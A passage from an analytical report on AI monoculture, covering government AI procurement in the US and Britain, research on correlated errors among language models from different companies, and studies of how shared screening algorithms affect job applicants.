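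GSA has proposed something similar for civilian purchases. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 would let the government use an AI system for "any lawful government purpose" and stop a contractor from refusing requests on the basis of its own policies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Companies on the schedule would have 60 days to accept the clause or leave, Baker Botts says. The clause would make it harder for a company to cut off a service that agencies depend on. It could also remove the providers whose models differ most in what they refuse to do, and those differences help protect a buyer against bad judgments that models share.

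### Britain's looser system

Britain has no direct equivalent of FedRAMP's central authorization. Suppliers on G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services, describe how they meet a national set of security principles, and each department judges whether that is good enough for its needs. A small supplier can join without first finding a government sponsor. But departments must do much of the security assessment themselves, and one with few security specialists may still choose a large company because it seems safer.

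The British government has also tried to keep its own tools independent of any one model. In 2025 it was running Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and paying for use through existing cloud contracts. It signed memoranda with all three companies that year, but these did not oblige departments to buy anything. Buying this way gives up some of the discount that a single national buyer might win. But officials can change the model behind a tool without retraining its users, which avoids much of the lock-in that occurs when staff get used to a company's own chatbot. Humphrey still depends on the same few developers as the American agencies.

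## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Having several AI companies to choose from protects people from a bad judgment only if the companies' models make mistakes on different cases. Researchers have compared hundreds of models on the same questions and found that they share many more mistakes than chance would produce, even when rival companies built them. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions. The answer matters for the third link in the case against compute rules, the claim that fewer models means more correlated failures.

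### The effective number of independent models

When some estimates are too high and others too low, averaging them partly cancels the errors. Averaging helps much less if the same thing misled every estimator. Statisticians measure this overlap in errors with the correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together.

Take N models whose errors all have the same variance, σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. If the average correlation between pairs of models is r, the variance of their average error is

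σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

With M fully independent models it would be σ² ÷ M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents, so the last nine together add less than half of what one independent agent would.

| Average correlation | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
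|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1 ÷ r, a ceiling that no number of extra models can break through.

The formula applies to averages, but a hospital that keeps a second model as a backup needs to know how often both models are wrong at once. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5 percent of cases (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. So when the first model is wrong, the backup is also wrong 55 percent of the time.

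### Shared errors across companies

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses data from two public leaderboards, each of which records every model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The data cover 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. In a separate test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

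Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm they did so 60 percent of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42 percent against 12.7 percent by chance. (These are rates of agreement, not correlations, so they can't go into the formula above.)

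Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more, and as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 percent of their shared errors, and this rises to about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

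One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A buyer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have predicted this from the company names.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better, a task developers often give to AI when they train and test other models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs of answers, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues added three of Google's Gemini models, errors were no less correlated between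 leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) than among the Gemini models (0.40).

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the errors of Google's Gemma and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The experiment covered only a few models, but it is another reason not to judge how diverse a set of models is by their brand names.

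These shared errors can make a majority vote choose the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

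### Copies of one model against a mixture

Even if competing models make similar mistakes, it still matters somewhat whether everyone uses the same one. Two studies from 2026 found this by comparing the use of a single model with the use of different models on the same questions.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes small markets in which AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trading together were right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone (70.2 percent). Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 made no clear difference. In separate tests of four small models, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two copies of the same model and 0.40 between two different models. By the formula, ten copies are equivalent to 1.4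 independent agents, and ten different models to 2.2.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so the models may have looked more alike than they would on other questions. But Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar gap on a very different task. They asked 15 open-weight models to estimate sizes and quantities, and collected 2.5 million answers. The correlation between two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were equivalent to 1.65.

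Each model in this experiment had its own typical error on each question, which accounted for almost all of its total error. Its repeated answers varied only a little around that typical error. Averaging removes the variation but not the typical error, so teams of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of just 1.7 percent. Letting the copies debate made them agree more but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

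Errors by different companies' models seem to be most correlated when the models forecast real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. At that correlation, the three models together would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the models might have seen the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions they had answered suspiciously well, and the mean correlation was still high, at 0.78.

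He compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range he takes from earlier research. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two people might independently put the chance of an election upset at 30 and 40 percent. Both estimates will be too low if the upset happens and too high if it doesn't, so their errors will be correlated even if they used none of the same sources. The size of this effect depends on which questions a study uses.

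Still, the models made plenty of avoidable errors that they could have in common. Their Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models had only the question's title, some background and what they had learned in training.

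### Why rival models might err alike

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, systems that share parts, such as training data or a foundation model, will tend to fail the same people.

To test the effect of shared training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on loan records, census surveys and a third dataset. They trained a separate model for each of several predictions about the same people, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a different sample of the same size from the same population. Accuracy was almost identical either way, but the models with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often. An auditor who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed this difference, as would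 one who checked only racial groups, because the overlap was much stronger for individuals.

Bommasani and colleagues trained image models to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. They adapted some from CLIP, a foundation model for images, and trained the others from scratch. The models trained from scratch failed together more than those adapted from CLIP, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only data they had seen, while CLIP's much larger training set protected the models adapted from it. Sharing a foundation model may therefore matter less than how narrow the shared training data is.

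In the language experiments, the number of shared parameters was also a poor predictor of how homogeneous the results were. One adaptation method left 99.92 percent of the foundation model's parameters unchanged and another could change all of them, but their results were about equally homogeneous.

Later training could also make models more alike. In preference training, a developer adjusts a model to favour whichever of two answers people, or another model, preferred. Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between copies of the same open-weight model before and after this step. It rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a large one. Hossain and colleagues tried a different training method on three small models, and the correlation between them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The first experiment compared copies of one model and the second compared mostly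 different models, so preference training may make copies of the same model more alike without having that effect on different models.

Models may also share mistakes because they learn from human writing. Spiro grouped the Metaculus questions by topic and found that the models' errors followed much the same pattern across topics as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. This would fit models having learned people's biases from text, but he had only five topics to compare, so it is at most weak evidence. If models do learn biases this way, competing developers that train on the same public web will keep reproducing them, however many developers there are.

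### The dispute over measurement

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* presents the most serious challenge to all these figures. It shows that different reasonable assumptions about how independent models behave, which the paper calls null models, lead to opposite conclusions. One of its three authors, Nikhil Garg, also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and another, Manish Raghavan, helped define algorithmic monoculture.

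Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Two models answer every easy question correctly and get each hard one wrong half the time, independently of each other, so each makes about 10 mistakes. An analyst who sees only these totals would expect both models to be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 question, but they are both wrong on about 5. The correlation between their mistakes is 0.44, which makes the two models appear to be worth only 1.4 independent ones. An analyst who knows which questions are hard would expect 5 joint mistakes, because two independent models would both miss a quarter of the hard questions.

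On real tests, the analyst has to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* did this for the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, with a standard method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

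The results also depend on which models are compared. When the analysis covered only OpenAI's models on Helm, they seemed independent of each other, although they probably have much of their design and training in common. The method had treated every question that they all got wrong as hard. Some other companies' models could answer those questions, and when they were added to the analysis, the OpenAI models began to look alike. In the example above, a third model that answered all 20 "hard" questions correctly would suggest that the first two shared a blind spot. If almost every model in a study has the same blind spot, the method will wrongly classify the questions they miss as hard.

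For this reason, the Helm models may be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so similar that the data cannot reveal their similarity. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* does not establish which explanation is correct. Among the Hugging Face models, which are more varied, some excess correlation remained after accounting for difficulty. These models formed two clusters that matched who had built them more closely than which subjects they were good at.

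The paper also proves that a flexible enough null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, what they will count as an innocent cause. They should then repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds.

Some later studies used stricter baselines. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and allowed for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. The models still shared more errors than expected, but the baseline did not fully adjust for questions that are hard for every model. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found that the correlation among leading models stayed at 0.47. But they measured difficulty by the errors of five small open-weight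 models, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with the errors of the leading models. A question that a small model gets wrong may be easy for Claude Opus 5, so the adjustment could hardly have changed the result.

Answer keys can also make correct answers look like shared mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. In a third case, the models gave an energy per mole, while the key listed the same quantity per gram. Other cases look like real shared mistakes. On one physics problem, the models all counted the turns of an accelerating object the same way and reached 2,500, while the answer in the key was 3,536.

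The cause of shared mistakes matters less to a user than to a regulator. If a bank's second model fails on the same 5 cases as its first, it gives the bank no protection on those cases, whether they were hard or both models had learned the same falsehood. The cause matters when someone has to choose a remedy. If the questions are hard for any model, users need better models or a human check, but if the developers all used the same flawed data, a developer with different data could help.

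Comparing copies of one model with mixtures of different models avoids part of the problem, because both groups face the same questions. In both the betting markets and the estimates, the correlation was about 0.3 higher between two answers from one model than between answers from two different models, and difficulty alone can't explain that gap. The gap is the best available evidence for the third link, that relying on a single model produces more shared errors, but it is much smaller than the gap between one model and truly independent models.

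### When more models cannot replace more data

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether developers can deliberately avoid joint errors. They studied a simplified setting in which several lenders or employers use yes-or-no models trained on the same dataset, and asked when training more models makes it less likely that all of them are wrong about the same person.

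Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on the source of the error. Models trained on the same data may share an error when the data contain no information about some applicants. Suppose lenders train their models on shared records of 1,000 past borrowers, and one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group that always repays its loans. The chance that the records include nobody from the group is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If they include nobody, every model may reject the group's members, and training 20 models instead of 2 will not fix the problem.

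More data reduces the chance of missing the group, which falls to 0.7 percent with 5,000 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid needing this extra data. To reduce the risk of a joint error on a given person to γ, developers may need to multiply their data by an amount that grows with log(1/γ). In the lending example, reducing the risk to 1 percent takes about 4.6 times the original 1,000 records, and reducing it to 0.01 percent takes about 9.2 times.

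At other times, the data are good enough and the error comes from chance events in training, such as the random numbers that a model starts with. Retraining on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for "replicable" training methods, which usually make the same prediction about a person when they start from the same random numbers but learn from a different sample. If q is the chance that one model is wrong about the person, and ρ is the chance that a change of sample alters the prediction, then the chance that k retrained models are all wrong is at most

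(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developers might have drawn, provided q is below one half. If q is 10 percent and ρ is 1 percent, then for at least 90 percent of datasets, three models would all be wrong at most 2.7 percent of the time. Three models trained on separate datasets would all be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). Replicable methods also need a great deal of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data between models unless replicability is useful for another reason.

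The proofs don't cover foundation models, whose developers usually have overlapping but not identical data. They do suggest asking whether a new provider has data that others lack. A company that trains on the same public text as its competitors can correct some random errors, but it can't fill in facts or groups of people missing from that text. A company with exclusive hospital records or court archives may add a model whose mistakes are more independent of the others', even if its design is ordinary.

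### How much protection another provider adds

Suppose a market has three leading providers and would have had six without compute rules. If their models made mistakes independently, the rules would have halved the protection against shared mistakes. But Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between companies. At that correlation, three models give as much protection as 1.6 independent ones and six give as much as 1.9, so the rules would have removed the equivalent of about 0.3 of an independent model.

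At the same correlation, a second provider adds the equivalent of 0.41 of an independent model, while a sixth adds only 0.07. A rule that leaves an agency with one authorized model, as the Pentagon had until early 2026, therefore reduces model diversity much more than a rule that cuts the market from six providers to five.

Regulation also explains less of the danger than a count of companies implies. Models make the same mistakes partly because developers train on the same web pages and because some questions are hard, and compute thresholds caused neither. The rules could account for at most about a seventh of the concentration in the market for models, and probably far less, so they should account for an even smaller share of the shared errors by reducing the number of providers.

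Rules could still do harm by excluding unusual models. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small open-weight judges to the six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The case for protecting open-weight developers is weaker than this suggests, because the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok together. However, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of weaker models was right and a stronger group, mostly GPT models, was wrong. Buyers have to weigh independence against accuracy for their own work.

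An agency can also look for pairs of models that are both accurate and different. Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in models' ordinary writing. The pairs whose writing differed most had about half the excess shared error of the pairs whose writing differed least, even though the errors came from separate tests. The method needs only the models' answers, so an agency could try it on closed models before choosing a backup.

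Shared mistakes are less of a problem among models that sort people than the studies of test questions suggest. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the wording of the instructions changed.

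All these figures concern wrong answers rather than outages. If one provider's service stops, a rival can take over even if its model makes the same mistakes, unless both providers depend on the same cloud.

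## What shared algorithms do to the people they judge

Shared mistakes matter most to people who face many decision-makers in turn, such as job applicants. Hiring is also the best-studied use of shared algorithms. If employers all rely on the same algorithm, they may make worse hires overall than if each had used its own judgment, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer. Every employer may also turn down some of the same applicants for the same reason.

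### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither can see how good the candidates really are. A firm can rank them by its own judgment, which is independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

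Suppose the pool has one outstanding candidate and several hundred ordinary ones. A firm's own judgment puts the outstanding candidate first half the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. When either method misses her, she lands at a random place further down the list, almost certainly too low for anyone to hire her. A firm's chance of getting her depends on what both firms do:

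| | Rival uses its own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgment | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

For example, if only one of the two firms uses the algorithm, that firm has a 70 percent chance of hiring her when it hires first. When it hires second, the rival must also have missed her, so its chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. The average of the two is 52.5 percent.

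Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The chance that either of them hires the outstanding candidate then falls from 75 to 70 percent, because a shared list gives them one try at spotting her instead of the two they had when they judged independently.

In this example, the harm occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between two-thirds and 75 percent. Below two-thirds, once one firm has adopted the algorithm, the other does better by keeping its own judgment. Together they then find the candidate more often than two private judgments would. Above 75 percent, the shared list does better than two private judgments.

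Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a harmful range exists, no matter how good the firms' own judgment is, if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

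Both conditions hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They don't hold in every model. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time and favours better candidates at each step, sharing a ranking makes no difference in itself, and firms should use the most accurate one. In one case with 15 candidates, sharing a ranking was slightly better than using an independent one of equal accuracy.

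The losses in the paper's worked examples are small. With two firms, three candidates and normally distributed errors, the total value of the hires can be about 4 percent lower than if both firms had used their own judgment. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

### A limit on the loss

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) worked out how large the loss can get in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best total that firms could reach by coordinating their choice of rankings to the worst total they could reach when each chooses for itself. In the example above, the firms do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its own judgment. Together they then find the outstanding candidate 85 percent of the time. They end up at 70 percent, so the ratio is about 1.2.

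The paper proves that the ratio never exceeds 2, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. The proof starts with the candidates firms would hire under the best arrangement and looks at what happens to them when firms choose rankings for themselves. If earlier firms take candidates worth at least half of that group's total value, the firms already have at least half the best result. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and each firm could capture its share by switching to the ranking it would have used in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching alone, the firms together must already be doing at least that well.

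The loss can come close to half in an extreme case. Suppose 100 firms choose from a vast pool with only two valuable candidates, one slightly better than the other. One shared tool always ranks the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another always ranks both valuable candidates in the first 100 places. Each firm prefers the tool that identifies the best candidate, so the firms almost certainly hire only one of the two. With the other tool, they would have hired both.

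One of the bound's two assumptions is that no candidate has negative value to a firm, but a bad hire can cost a firm more than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan built cases in which the total value was negative when both firms used the algorithm and positive under a better arrangement, so a ratio of the two totals would be meaningless.

The rankings must also be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Bias can break this condition. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to

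1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²

For example, if bias makes the wrong order up to twice as likely as the right one, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 5. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not gravely threaten overall welfare in markets like this one. That conclusion is reasonable for employers with fairly unbiased tools. But their bound applies to the total value of the people hired, so it would be the same whether different applicants lost out each time or the same ones always did.

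### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tracks applicants across the employers they applied to. Its data come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms, and cover 4,197,168 applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random players. On average, the model did not recommend 41.8 percent of applicants. The study counts them as rejected because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

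Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with the share expected if the decisions were independent, using each position's real rejection rate. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, independent decisions would leave about one applicant in 6,000 rejected for all ten (0.418¹⁰).

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. The result for four applications is firmer because it covers 35,712 people. About 10 percent of them got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3 percent expected if each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants.

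Identical models explain little of this excess. Although 42 models served more than one employer, few applicants were assessed by the same model at different firms. A likelier cause is that different models used the same evidence. When someone applied again within 330 days, pymetrics reused the stored results of the earlier games, so a poor performance could also affect later applications.

Differences in applicants' ability could also explain some of the repeated rejections. The study had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so it cannot show how many were mistakes.

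For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if the employers' decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of centralized screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that make some real applicants fail repeatedly.

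A simulation gives better evidence on whether the rejected applicants were unsuitable for every job. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs they had not applied for. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared an applicant with a model the person had already faced, which left an average of 145 models per person. When they drew models at random from these sets, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Applying to more employers therefore helps, but much less than an applicant would expect from the number of employers.

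The study also found racial differences that were not visible in pymetrics' overall figures. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which passes that test. When each position was tested separately, about 11 percent failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. An audit that combines data from all of a vendor's clients can miss this, and New York City's official example for auditing hiring software appears to combine data in this way.

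These results may not apply to vendors that screen résumés or interviews. The pymetrics models were small classifiers trained on game scores, not foundation models, and the data end around the time ChatGPT was released. The researchers also didn't know whom employers hired.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture doesn't change how many people go without work. They separately test whether it puts any particular person at greater risk of being one of them.

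Suppose A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each, and Firm 1 hires first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank three people in six ways, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last, so C's risk is one-third.

With separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out if Firm 1 ranks A or B first, as it does in four of its six rankings, and Firm 2 ranks the other one above C, as it does in three of its six. This happens in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, again one-third.

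C can miss out on a job without being last on any list. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, and C is unemployed despite being second on both lists. Separate algorithms therefore aren't necessarily safer, even though they are less likely to all rank C last.

The odds are equal only if we know nothing about the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranked some social group at the bottom, a shared one would certainly shut a group out, while separate ones might each shut out a different group and leave everyone with some chance. If no algorithm were that biased, separate ones would be riskier, because they could still exclude a whole group by accident. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic.

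They also question whether a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year. A good algorithm should take account of new qualifications and recent work, and when a shared ranking changes who is at the bottom, it also changes who goes without a job. When firms rank candidates separately, the same person can be left out even after every ranking changes. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C while Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. B is unemployed, and remains so if both lists are reversed.

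This defence works less well for a system like pymetrics. Hedden and Raghavan regard an algorithm that uses only fixed characteristics as a caricature, but pymetrics stores game results for 330 days, which makes them fixed for most of a year. An applicant who improves in that time can't show it in the games.

The two papers also measure different losses. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, argues elsewhere that an applicant has no chance at a job unless a human considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a rejected applicant did have a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had one when the season began. They see little benefit in passing the first screening if the applicant doesn't get the job. The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applicants, about 1,400 of whom would have received a recommendation, so most of those recommended must still have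 missed out on that job. The hiring study is therefore good evidence that some people repeatedly lose the chance to have a human consider their applications, but it doesn't show that they stay unemployed longer.

### What a shared judgment loses

Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. One is that a shared algorithm loses the benefit of many independent opinions. They discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which many firms score candidates separately and a candidate needs a high score from only one of them. As the number of firms grows, it becomes almost certain that only the best candidates get jobs, provided very large scoring errors are rare. If such errors are common, hiring becomes closer to random.

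Real employers benefit less than this because their judgments aren't independent. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates, and different companies' language models share many errors. Hedden and Raghavan add that competition should limit the damage, since a firm can gain by finding good people whom other firms' algorithms miss. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) also found that firms sharing an algorithm can do much better overall if they use its scores strategically instead of following its recommendations.

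Firms may not do this if they leave the decision to a language model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players learned to make different choices when the rewards favoured it, while language models kept making similar ones. In the paper's own, more encouraging study of a freight market, AI agents agreed closely at first, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how the market was set up.

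The other objection, which Hedden and Raghavan call perhaps the most compelling, is that a shared algorithm may explore too little. Suppose the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate's profile. A hiring platform may count this as evidence of low quality and stop showing the profile, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. If recruiters used several separate platforms, another might still find the candidate.

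In one simulation, firms hired from a pool of 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from every hire. Firms that started with separate information made better hires than firms that all started with the same information, and their hires revealed more about which candidates were best. This was true even though firms in a shared system have to try lower-ranked candidates once the top ones are taken. The problem may be milder in practice because large platforms deliberately experiment with uncertain options.

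### Combining many judgments into one

Hedden and Raghavan propose to remedy both problems with an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgments of many. In the earlier example, a shared list could put the algorithm's first choice at the top and a recruiter's first choice next. Two firms hiring from it would find the outstanding candidate 85 percent of the time, which matches the best arrangement, and neither firm would have to give up the algorithm.

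In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people. Separate judgments were nearly as good, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. The ensemble also made much better hires than either alternative in the simulation of repeated hiring.

In these simulations, the firms' errors were independent, so averaging ten estimates would reduce the typical error by 68 percent. The correlation between leading language models from different companies is 0.42, and at that level the reduction would be only 31 percent.

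An ensemble may also be impractical. One employer might use a personality test and another might read applicants' social media, and a central company would have to collect both for everyone. Including human judgment would mean asking hiring managers at many firms for their opinions, which could defeat the purpose of automating the work. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge both difficulties.

Even a very good ensemble gives every employer the same list, so the people it wrongly puts at the bottom can't get a second opinion. A vendor could instead split its training data between different clients' models, as Cohen and colleagues recommend. They cite a result for problems where a perfect rule exists and the data are correctly labelled. In the worst case, as the data grow, the chance that two models trained on separate halves are both wrong about a random person falls faster than the error of one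 model trained on all the data. Applicants would benefit, but each employer might get a less accurate model because it was trained on only half the data. Employers, who choose the vendor, would probably prefer the ensemble.

### When the judge is a language model

Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument applies to foundation models whenever employers get much the same ranking from them. Whether they do depends partly on the instructions and information each employer gives the model.

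In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open-weight language models as recruiters. They wrote job advertisements for 76 occupations and had each model choose which of two invented applicants to call back. They then changed one applicant's apparent race, sex or age and repeated the test. They tested two versions of each model, from before and after post-training.

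Post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills and education to the job, but also made their decisions much more alike. The share of applicants rejected across the models rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2 percent for the least affected demographic group to 21.7 percent for the most affected.

Age was the main reason for the gap. Post-training made callbacks for older applicants 3.6 percent less likely, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. An older applicant would therefore gain little from employers using different models. For one model family, Bone and colleagues traced the added age bias to the stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The same stage also brought the largest improvement in judging qualifications, so a developer couldn't just leave it out.

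The test overstates how many people would end up without work. Some of the agreement reflects real differences in how well applicants fit the job, and someone who gets ten callbacks can accept only one job, which leaves the others for runners-up. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

The fixed-jobs argument doesn't apply to services such as speech recognition, where nobody gains if every system fails to understand someone's accent. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (Stanford HAI, 2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, speech and images. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one company improved its system, the benefit went mainly to people whom the other systems already served well, and users whom every system had failed gained the least.

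Nobody has published a study that follows real applicants across many employers that use foundation models for screening. Such a study would need linked records from the screening companies so that researchers could see the same person's results at different employers. To tell mistakes from sound rejections, researchers would also need to measure how well people did once hired, including some whom the models had rejected. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

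## The software monoculture debate from Windows to CrowdStrike

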